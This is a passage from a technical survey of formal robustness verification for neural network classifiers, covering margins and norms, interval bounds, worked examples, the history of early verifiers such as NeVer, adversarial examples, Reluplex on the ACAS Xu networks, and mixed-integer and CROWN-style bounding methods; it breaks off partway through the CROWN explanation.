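# Using formal robustness analysis to certify a classifier or repair it

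## What a robustness analysis says about a classifier

Formal robustness analysis uses mathematical proof to determine whether a classifier keeps its answer when its input changes slightly. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a photograph to "dog" or "zebra", or a file to "malware" or "harmless". Most of the classifiers analysed are neural networks, which learn from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. An analysis takes one trained network, one input and a stated set of changed versions of that input. If a proof covers the whole set, it can serve as a certificate that the answer is stable there. If some changed input gets a different answer, engineers can use that specific defect to retrain the network or to edit its weights, the numbers that training adjusted.

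Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that no one can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, which is why people train networks to do it. Nobody therefore expects a proof that a classifier is correct in every respect. But people can write down a partial requirement, for instance that slightly brighter copies of a dog photograph should still be classified as "dog". Networks often fail even these partial requirements. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Albarghouthi mentions a stop sign that a self-driving car can miss after light vandalism.

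### Scores, margins and distances

A neural network computes in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its graph consists of two straight pieces, and verifiers rely heavily on this property. The last layer gives one score per class, and the network assigns the input to the class with the highest score.

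For a class y and an input x, the margin is the score of y minus the highest score among the other classes:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), with the maximum over all classes j other than y.

While the margin is positive, the network gives x the label y. At zero there is a tie, and below zero another class wins.

Defining which changes count as small requires a distance, called a norm when applied to the difference between two inputs. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes in all coordinates. Moving from the point (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) covers a distance of 0.5 in ℓ∞, about 0.71 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ1. With two coordinates, the points within a distance ε of a given point fill a square in ℓ∞, a disc in ℓ2 and a diamond in ℓ1 (*SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li, 2020). Some work, such as *FocusBranch*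 (2026), uses the ℓ0 distance, which counts how many coordinates differ, however large the differences.

The changed inputs for which the label must hold form the perturbation set. Local robustness at an input x₀ with label y is then the statement

m(x) > 0 for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

Local robustness requires the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set to be positive, so checking it is a minimisation problem. It is one kind of specification, which is a set of inputs together with a condition that the outputs must meet on that set. It is called "local" because it concerns the inputs around a single input.

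This formula depends on two choices that no proof can check. One is the label, y. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines y as the label the network itself gives to x₀, while *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) uses the correct label. Under the first definition, a network that consistently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign passes the test.

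The analyst must also choose the set of altered images, which means judging which changes should leave the label the same. Albarghouthi considers a handwritten 7 with a stray white dot on the black background, where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. The dotted image is at ℓ∞ distance 1 from the clean one. But the ℓ∞ set with ε = 1 contains every possible image, including an all-black one, and it would be absurd to require the label "seven" for all of them. The ℓ2 set of the same radius is a much better choice because it also contains the dotted image but allows only a few pixels to change by much.

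### Proved, violated, unknown

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown", which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1, −1 and 0. If the verdict is "violated", the verifier also returns a counterexample, a specific input in the perturbation set on which the classifier breaks the specification. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A "proved" verdict covers infinitely many inputs, so running the network cannot confirm it, and the verdict is only as reliable as the verifier.

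This is why soundness matters. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question put to it. *FAME* (2026) describes soundness as the absence of false positives and completeness as the absence of false negatives. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, but it is much harder to build a sound verifier that also proves something.

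Most sound verifiers compute a lower bound on the smallest margin in the set rather than the smallest margin itself. A positive bound proves that the margin is positive throughout the set, but a negative bound is inconclusive, because the true minimum may be well above it. Albarghouthi calls this a one-sided check. A complete verifier goes further by splitting the problem into smaller cases, bounding each one, and splitting again those that remain open. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes this process as running until it reaches an answer or a timeout. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, and every known exact method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, so in practice complete verifiers also return "unknown". Kaulen and colleagues report that hard cases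 often cannot be solved with any reasonable amount of computation.

Li and colleagues define verification with only two outputs, so "not verified" from an incomplete verifier can mean either that a counterexample exists or that the bound was too loose to determine whether one exists.

Formal analysis is useful because an attack can miss a misclassified input. An ordinary test checks one input, whereas an attack searches the perturbation set for one that changes the label. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, moves the input step by step in the direction that most lowers the correct class's score relative to the others, and moves it back whenever it leaves the set. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where this failed on a handwritten eight. With ε = 0.1, an attack with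 200 steps and 10 random restarts found only an image that the network still read as an eight. Exhaustive search then found an image in the same set that the network read as a two.

A failed attack therefore doesn't settle whether the classifier is robust around an input. A "verifier" that returned "proved" whenever an attack found nothing would accept every robust input, but it would also accept any non-robust input on which the attack failed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) observes that such a method is complete but not sound, and a guarantee requires soundness.

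The verdict determines what one can do next. A "proved" verdict can become a certificate once its limits are stated alongside it. A "violated" verdict helps with repair, because the counterexample and its correct label form a training example that the network is known to get wrong. An "unknown" verdict provides neither a guarantee nor a failing input, so the remaining options are to give the verifier more time, use a more precise method or test a smaller ε.

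### A classifier with two inputs

A network small enough to analyse by hand shows all three verdicts. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and chooses between classes A and B:

- score of A: ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- score of B: 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5

The margin of A is therefore m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5. At the input (1, 1), the scores are 2 and 0.5, so the network classifies it as A with a margin of 1.5. Suppose A is correct and each coordinate may move by up to ε, so the perturbation set is a square centered on (1, 1). How large can ε be before the classification changes?

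Interval arithmetic gives a quick partial answer. It replaces each number in the calculation with a range that is sure to contain it. The sum of two ranges goes from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. When one range is subtracted from another, the lower end of the result is the first range's lower end minus the second's upper end, and the upper end is the first's upper end minus the second's lower end. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the output range. For any ε up to 1, the steps are as follows.

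1. Each coordinate lies in [1 − ε, 1 + ε].
2. So x₁ + x₂ lies in [2 − 2ε, 2 + 2ε], and x₁ − x₂ lies in [−2ε, 2ε].
3. After the ReLUs, the first range stays as it was and the second becomes [0, 2ε].
4. The score of A is at least 2 − 2ε, and the score of B is at most 4ε + 0.5.
5. Hence m ≥ (2 − 2ε) − (4ε + 0.5) = 1.5 − 6ε.

Gowal and colleagues do the same calculation for a whole layer at once, a method they call interval bound propagation. They keep the centre and half-width of each range. The centres pass through the layer like any other input, and the half-widths pass through the same weights with the minus signs removed. In the example, this turns input half-widths of ε and ε into a half-width of 2ε for each hidden unit. The whole analysis takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

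The bound is imprecise because it combines two scores that no single input can produce together. The score of A falls to 2 − 2ε only when x₁ is at its lower end, and the score of B rises to 4ε + 0.5 only when x₁ is at its upper end. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate the effect with the same two expressions. If x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], the sum of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ is 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and gives [−4, 4], twice the true width.

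Splitting the analysis into cases removes the slack. The first ReLU stays on throughout the square because x₁ + x₂ is above zero for every ε below 1. Only the second ReLU may be on or off, so there are two cases.

If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs zero and m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. The smallest possible value is 1.5 − 2ε.

If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the second ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and m = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5. Each coordinate now appears once, so x₁ no longer has opposing effects on m. The smallest value of m is 1.5 − 4ε, at the corner (1 + ε, 1 − ε), where x₁ is largest and x₂ is smallest. That corner satisfies x₁ ≥ x₂, so it belongs to this case and the network attains the value.

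Together the two cases cover the whole square, so the exact minimum is the smaller of their results, 1.5 − 4ε. The split helps because it makes the whole expression linear, so its terms can be collected. If the second case had kept separate ranges for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the bound would have stayed at 1.5 − 6ε.

| ε | Interval bound | Exact minimum | Verdict from intervals | Verdict after the split |
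|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | proved | not needed |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | unknown | proved |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | unknown | violated at (1.5, 0.5) |

At ε = 0.2, the score of A is at least 1.6 and the score of B is at most 1.3, so interval arithmetic proves that the label stays A. At ε = 0.3, the two ranges overlap, although no input in the square changes the label. At ε = 0.5, the square includes the point (1.5, 0.5), where A scores 2 and B scores 2.5, so the margin is −0.5 and the network answers B. The network is robust for every ε below 0.375, but interval arithmetic can prove this only for ε below 0.25.

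A verdict at one ε often settles the verdict at others. A smaller ε gives a smaller square inside the original, so the proof at 0.3 also covers 0.2. A counterexample stays inside every larger square, so a violation at one radius is also a violation at every larger radius, as Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*.

Even here an attack can miss the counterexample. If ε = 0.5 and the search starts at (1, 1), x₁ − x₂ is exactly zero. Standard software treats the ReLU as flat at zero, so the second unit contributes no slope and the search lowers both coordinates together. It stops at the corner (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 0.5, and misses the counterexample at (1.5, 0.5). Random restarts help, since any start with x₁ greater than x₂ leads straight to (1.5, 0.5), but every start with x₁ less than x₂ ends at (0.5, 0.5)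 again. Blind sampling is even weaker when violations are rare. At ε = 0.4 the failing points fill only 1/384 of the square, and a hundred random points would all miss them about three times in four.

Two cases were enough here because one of the two hidden units was settled in advance. Each additional undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so verifiers for large networks need better bounds and a careful choice of what to split.

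### From a verdict to a certificate

The proof at ε = 0.3 supports a statement that someone else could rely on: in exact real arithmetic, the network with the two scores given above assigns class A to every point whose coordinates each lie within 0.3 of (1, 1). Leave out any part of that sentence and the claim becomes vague or false. In general a complete certificate has to state:

- The exact model, down to its weights. Training the same design again from a different random seed produces a different network, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports, as its title has it, extreme variance between such networks. A repaired network is a new model too. Bosman and colleagues point out that even small changes to the weights can alter which ReLUs are active, so earlier results need a fresh check.
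- The input and the label that must hold around it, with a note on whether that label is the correct one or merely the network's own.
- The perturbation set, meaning the norm, the value of ε and the scale behind it. Gowal and colleagues measure ε on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. On the familiar scale from 0 to 255, their ε of 0.1 is 25.5 brightness levels.
- The confidence, if the method is statistical. Li and colleagues distinguish deterministic verifiers, which never certify an input that is not robust, from probabilistic ones, which may do so with a small probability fixed beforehand, such as 0.1%.
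- The arithmetic for which the proof holds. A deployed network computes with rounded numbers on particular hardware, and Szász and colleagues argue that a proof about the real-number function does not automatically carry over to it.

A certificate of this kind covers one input. To assess a whole classifier, researchers run the verifier on a test set and report certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves locally robust at the chosen ε. They also report clean accuracy, the share that the network classifies correctly without any perturbation. An "unknown" result lowers certified accuracy just as a failure does. Gowal and colleagues, for example, gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, then fell back on a method that needed less computation, and counted the image as attackable if both failed.

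Certified accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the verifier, and a better verifier can raise it while the network stays the same. It is a lower bound on the share of test images that the network classifies both correctly and robustly. Attacks give an upper bound, because each successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, an attack breaks 20 of those, and a verifier proves robustness for 55 of the remaining 70. The network is then both correct and robust on between 55 and 70 images, with the other 15 undecided. Certified accuracy is not a guarantee for images outside the test set; *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats it as an estimate that helps designers compare networks.

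The 20 images on which the attack succeeded are candidates for repair. Repair changes the trained network to remove known violations while keeping its other behaviour the same. Training a new model starts from fresh weights and fits all the data again, so the new model may answer differently even on inputs that the old one handled well.

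## The first verifier and retraining on its output, 2010 to 2016

Researchers first verified neural networks that predict a number rather than choose a class. Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, wanted to replace large look-up tables in aircraft software with small networks. He ran the network on a regular grid of test inputs and used the maximum rate at which its output can change to bound the output between grid points. His patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, gives the example of measuring the fuel quantity in an aircraft's tanks. In it, he also argues that a trained network is a fixed function, so an engineer can verify it without considering how it was trained, even if training is unpredictable. The method suits networks with few inputs because, at ten grid points per input, a network with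 three inputs needs a thousand tests and one with six needs a million.

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) credit Zakrzewski with the first method for verifying simple networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) added an automatic solver to search for violations and a way to retrain the network on what the solver found. They called their program NeVer.

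### Bounding the predictions for a robot arm

Their network took the six joint angles of an industrial robot arm and predicted the position of the arm's tip along one axis. It had three hidden units, and they trained it on 141 examples from a simulator. In every example the tip lay between −0.35 m and 0.35 m, the range they considered safe. The specification required the prediction to stay in that range for every permitted combination of joint angles. Unlike local robustness, this requirement covered the whole input domain.

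The network was accurate by ordinary standards. Pulina and Tacchella repeatedly left out one example, trained on the rest and predicted the missing one. The root mean square error was 0.024 m and the largest error was 0.123 m.

The hidden units used the logistic function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that rises from 0 to 1. Its exponential makes exact reasoning difficult, so the verifier enclosed the curve in boxes, each covering a piece of the axis of width p. The curve is steepest at r = 0, where its slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over each piece. Each box therefore starts at the curve's height at the left end and extends p/4 upwards. With p = 0.5, the box between r = 1 and r = 1.5 runs from 0.731 to 0.856, while the curve only reaches 0.818. Once the curve is within p/4 of 0 or 1, a single box covers the rest of the axis in that direction.

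With boxes in place of curves, the network produces a range that is sure to contain the real output. NeVer then works in a loop:

1. HySAT, a solver for logical combinations of arithmetic constraints, looks for joint angles at which the range extends beyond the required bounds.
2. If there are none, the real network meets the bounds too, and NeVer returns "safe".
3. If HySAT finds some, it returns them as a small interval for each angle. NeVer runs the real network at the midpoints, and if the output breaks the bounds, it returns "unsafe".
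4. Otherwise the alarm was false. NeVer divides p by 1.1, which makes every box narrower and shorter, and starts again.

Pulina and Tacchella began with p = 0.5 and tried several bounds:

| Bounds on the prediction | Verdict | Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.35 m | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 s |
| ±0.45 m | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 s |
| ±0.55 m | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 s |
| ±0.575 m | safe | 11 | 6.16 s |
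| ±0.60 m | safe | 1 | 0.79 s |
| ±0.65 m | safe | 1 | 0.80 s |

The tightest proved range was 64% wider than the required one. The network's most extreme prediction must lie between 0.55 m and 0.575 m from zero. Verdicts on ranges with limits near that value needed the most rounds because only fine boxes could settle them.

The solver took much longer with finer boxes. For the easy bounds of ±0.65 m, it took 0.13 seconds at p = 0.5, about 30 seconds at p = 0.05 and about 27 hours at p = 0.005. These times were for a network with only three hidden units, so it made sense to start with coarse boxes and refine them only after a false alarm.

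### Retraining on the false alarms

Pulina and Tacchella also used the false alarms to repair the network. A false alarm is an input where the real network would break the bounds if it were slightly less precise, and they suspected that these weak spots also harmed the real network. They tested this first with correct labels from the simulator and then without them.

The first weak spot came from the check of ±0.575 m. There the network predicted 0.484 m, while the simulator gave 0.17 m. The prediction was within ±0.575 m, so the alarm was false for those bounds, but it violated the required ±0.35 m. Its error of 0.314 m was two and a half times the largest error in the leave-one-out test.

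They added this input, with the simulator's output for it, to the 141 examples and trained a new network. NeVer proved that its predictions stay within ±0.40 m. For comparison, they trained ten networks with one randomly chosen extra example each, and the tightest bounds for these ranged from ±0.47 m to ±0.60 m. Adding an example from a second weak spot reduced the proved bounds to ±0.355 m, compared with ±0.40 m to ±0.56 m for ten new comparison networks. This is weak evidence because training has a random element and each round had only one targeted network. But if the choice of example made no difference, the targeted network would have the tightest bounds of the eleven in both rounds only about once in 121 attempts.

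Often no simulator is available to supply the right answer. The automatic version of the repair therefore labels each weak spot with the network's own prediction and trains a new network inside the loop. That label always lies within the bounds under test, because otherwise the counterexample would have been real. But the label can still be wrong. At the first weak spot, it would have been 0.484 m instead of the correct 0.17 m. The automatic repair reached proved bounds of ±0.45 m, but ±0.425 m and the required ±0.35 m remained unsafe.

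Pulina and Tacchella also tried the automatic repair with p fixed at 0.5. It again reached ±0.45 m, but took 36 rounds and 59 seconds, compared with 3 rounds and about 3 seconds when the boxes also shrank. The added examples amounted to about a quarter of the original training set, and the authors warned of overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but does worse on others.

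The repair was not guaranteed to succeed, and even training with the simulator's labels left the network just short of the required range. Pulina and Tacchella also report cases where training with a single extra example left NeVer unable to confirm bounds it had proved before. Earlier proofs therefore did not carry over to the retrained network, and the loop supplied a new one only if it ended with "safe". Pulina and Tacchella had no theoretical explanation for why weak spots helped, and they gave no prediction errors for the repaired networks, so the drawdown, the accuracy lost on inputs unrelated to the repair, is unknown.

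A 2016 post on the blog decomposition.al, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, raised further objections. If an output must stay in a range, a programmer can simply clip it to that range. Retraining inside a loop is feasible when training takes under a second, but large networks can take days or weeks to train. It was also unclear what "safe" would mean for a classifier, which has no numerical range to stay in. The blogger suggested starting from local safety, a property in a follow-up paper, *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks* (Tacchella, 2012). As the blogger understood it, local safety requires that an input close to a training example get an output close to that example's output. Local robustness is a similar requirement for class labels.

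Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2024) present a successor to NeVer, *NeVer2*, which combines network design, training and verification in one graphical program. In most of their tests, it was slower than α,β-CROWN, the verifier that had won the field's last three annual competitions.

### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial examples in deep image classifiers and so gave robustness analysis a new subject. They looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier f give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

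minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Solving this exactly is hard, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for label l. They adjusted the weight until the label changed. This finds a small change, but not necessarily the smallest.

They found a nearly invisible change for every image they tried, in every network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one network misclassified only 1.64% of normal test images. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square), on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training image. Random noise about 17 times as strong made the digits hardly legible, yet about half still got the right label.

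Adversarial examples made for one network could also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images. They made adversarial examples for the first, enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel and gave the images to the second, which misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

They also mixed adversarial examples into the training data and kept replacing them as the network changed. The test error of a small MNIST network fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The network improved only when they generated adversarial versions of the hidden layers' outputs as well as of the images. These figures measure errors on normal digits, so they don't show how many adversarial examples remained.

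The paper also sketches a proof method that resembles Zakrzewski's growth rates. For each layer, one can compute a number L so that changing the layer's input by a length d changes its output by at most L·d. Multiplying these numbers gives a bound for the whole network. If the product is small, no small change to an image can alter its label, provided the classifier chose that label by a comfortable margin. A large product is inconclusive. For AlexNet, a large photograph classifier, the eight bounds that Szegedy and colleagues list multiply to about 790,000, which is far too large to certify anything useful.

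### Measuring robustness with linear programs

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) greatly reduced the computation needed to train on such failures. Its method changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the loss, so it needs only one gradient calculation. Training on the altered images lowered the test error of another MNIST network.

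In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) objected to how researchers judged such training. Researchers typically generated failures with one method, retrained the network on them, and then counted how many failures the same method could still find. A lower count might mean only that the network had adapted to that method.

Bastani and colleagues wanted an independent measure based on the ℓ∞ distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label. They wrote the network as a set of constraints in which each ReLU is either off or on. Solving these exactly would give the true distance, but there were too many on-off combinations for this to be practical, so they fixed each ReLU in its state at the original image. The network is linear in the region where those states hold, so finding the nearest image there with a given wrong label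 becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. They also considered only the label with the second-highest score.

The linear program can overstate a network's robustness, as it does for the two-input network from the first section. At (0.9, 1.1), the second ReLU is off because x₁ − x₂ is negative. With that ReLU fixed, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and first reaches zero at distance 0.75, which is the value the linear program returns. If the search may cross into the region where the ReLU is on, the margin becomes −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5 and reaches zero at distance 0.475. The linear program misses this closer failure, so, like an attack, it can find failures but cannot rule them out.

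Even so, the linear programs found far more failures than L-BFGS did. Bastani and colleagues tested LeNet, a small digit classifier, and counted the images with a failure within 20 brightness levels out of 255. They then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training with the failures added, once using those from L-BFGS and once using those from their own method.

| LeNet version | Accuracy | Images with a failure found by L-BFGS | Images with a failure found by linear programs |
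|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Two rounds on L-BFGS failures | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Two rounds on linear-program failures | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Fine-tuning on L-BFGS failures cut the L-BFGS count by a quarter but hardly changed the other count. Measuring only with L-BFGS would therefore have greatly overstated the gain. The fast method of Goodfellow and colleagues would have been even more misleading, since it found one failure of the original network on the 10,000 test images.

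The same caution applies to the paper's own repair. It removed 30% of the failures found by the paper's measure, but only 15% of those found by L-BFGS. The L-BFGS failure rate fell from 1.32% to 1.12%, a difference of about 20 images in 10,000. This improvement carried over to the other measure better than that of the L-BFGS repair, but it was small.

The repair achieved very little on a larger network. Bastani and colleagues applied it to a 23-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The share of images with a failure fell from 61.5% to 59.6%, and accuracy fell from 91.31% to 90.35%. They concluded that significant improvement would need new techniques.

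### What was missing in 2016

By 2016 researchers had good evidence that accurate image classifiers misclassified some images close to ordinary ones, and that retraining on those images could remove some of the errors. They could also write local robustness as an exact set of constraints, but they could not solve those constraints for image classifiers of realistic size. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, had just proposed an automated framework for verifying image classification under changes such as scratches or different lighting. A year later, when solvers built specially for ReLU networks had appeared, Bunel and colleagues still judged verification methods far from able to handle realistic networks.

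Neither Pulina and Tacchella nor Bastani and colleagues could guarantee in advance that retraining would fix the chosen failures, avoid creating new ones nearby or preserve the network's other behaviour. Later methods repeated retraining until a verifier found no more counterexamples, but doing this for image classifiers first required a verifier that could prove none were left.

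## Proofs that a label holds around an input, from 2017

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that treats every ReLU exactly and handles networks with 300 of them. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

Like NeVer, the solver looks for a counterexample and reports a proof if none exists. Most of the constraints are linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, either finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints or shows that none exist. The ReLU constraints are not linear. If z is a ReLU's input and y is its output, then either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z ≥ 0 and y = z. A solver that tried every combination of these two cases might have to solve up to 2³⁰⁰ linear programs for 300 ReLUs.

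Reluplex delays choosing whether each ReLU is on or off. It stores z and y as separate variables and temporarily allows values that violate y = max(0, z). In a small example from the paper, the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. The solver first raises the output to 0.5, which forces one ReLU to have y = 0.5 while its z is still 0. It repairs the mismatch by raising z to 0.5, then raises the network's input to match. All the constraints now hold, so the solver has found such an input without splitting the problem into cases. It splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times, solving one problem with the unit off and another with it on. It also narrows the range of each variable as it runs. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, these ranges determined whether each of the others was on or off.

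### Why the worst case stays hard

The same paper proves that the problem is NP-complete. The proof turns a classic logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals (a variable or its negation), and the puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause contains at least one true literal. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute the negation of x as 1 − x, and a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ as

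y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

A clause's value is 1 if at least one of its literals is true and 0 otherwise. The network outputs the sum of these values, which equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output can reach that number would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the proof needs extra units to exclude these. The units compute the sum ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) for a small δ. Katz and colleagues require this sum to lie between 0 and δ, but every x from 0 to 1 meets that condition. Requiring the sum to equal δ excludes the values in between, because it reaches δ only at x = 0 and x = 1.

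The result concerns the worst case, so verifiers could still be fast on the networks people train in practice. The progress since 2017 has come from developing such verifiers.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a system in development that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It was originally a look-up table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers had replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score, so the signs in the margin are reversed.

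Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can miss a fault between the tested points. Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements, including these:

| Requirement | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | proved for 41, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
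| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | all proved | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
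| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

The two requirements with violations led to different decisions. The 35 networks that rated "clear of conflict" worst were biased towards repeating their previous advice. On reflection, the analysts accepted this behaviour, so the requirement was wrong. The last violation was a real defect, because the counterexample confirmed what simulations had already suggested, that the network did not match the look-up table. The developers planned to retrain that network.

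Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness around five inputs of one network. Reluplex found counterexamples around the first input at ε = 0.05 and above, and proved robustness there at ε = 0.025. It proved robustness around the fifth input at every ε they tried, but the time rose from 6 seconds at ε = 0.01 to four hours at ε = 0.1, because a larger perturbation set leaves more ReLUs undecided.

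These networks have only five inputs, while even a small image of a digit has 784 pixels. Reluplex also computed with rounded numbers, and the Reluplex paper acknowledges that the safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness.

### A ReLU as a mixed-integer constraint

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, brought complete verification to image classifiers. They used a general-purpose optimiser for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU's input z is sure to lie between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Tjeng and colleagues add a switch a and write

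- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1.

If a = 0, the second line forces y = 0, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the third line becomes y ≤ z, so y = z. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

The optimiser starts by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If its solution doesn't settle the question, the optimiser sets one switch to 0 and then to 1 and solves both versions. The quality of l and u decides how often it has to do this. With fractional switches allowed, the constraints permit every y up to

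y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

If z really ranges from −1 to 1, this allows y up to 0.5 at z = 0, where the true value is 0. If the optimiser has only the loose range from −10 to 10, this allows y up to 5 at the same point. Errors of this size accumulate from layer to layer until the linear program is too imprecise to prove anything, and the optimiser has to split repeatedly.

Tight bounds also make some switches unnecessary, because a unit is always on if l ≥ 0 and always off if u ≤ 0. Tjeng and colleagues therefore quickly compute an interval for each unit first, and solve a linear program for a tighter one only if that interval contains zero. They also drop any class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest.

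On one digit classifier, the verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. It took 58 seconds when Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds for all possible images instead of only those in the perturbation set, and more than an hour when they replaced each unit's two bounds with a single symmetric bound.

The number of undecided ReLUs explains verification times much better than network size. Two of the classifiers had the same design, with 4,804 ReLUs each. The one trained to be easy to verify had an average of 121 undecided ReLUs per image. The one trained on adversarial examples had an average of 546, and verifying it took almost 40 times as long.

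Katz and colleagues had also tried a mixed-integer optimiser on eight simple questions about the aircraft networks. It solved three immediately but ran out of time on the five that needed splits. Reluplex solved all eight. On digit classifiers, however, Tjeng and colleagues reported that their mixed-integer program was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from another group's paper, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but different computers could not explain such a large gap.

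### Carrying linear bounds back to the input

Solving linear programs for thousands of units is slow, while interval bounds are fast to compute but loose. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which falls between the two in speed and tightness. DeepPoly, another well-known verifier, works similarly.

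The method begins with the triangle that the relaxed switch leaves for z and y. Its corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and it contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. CROWN encloses the graph between two straight lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, y = u·(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is y = λz, where λ can be any slope from 0 to 1.

With these lines, the verifier works backwards from the margin:

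1. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant.
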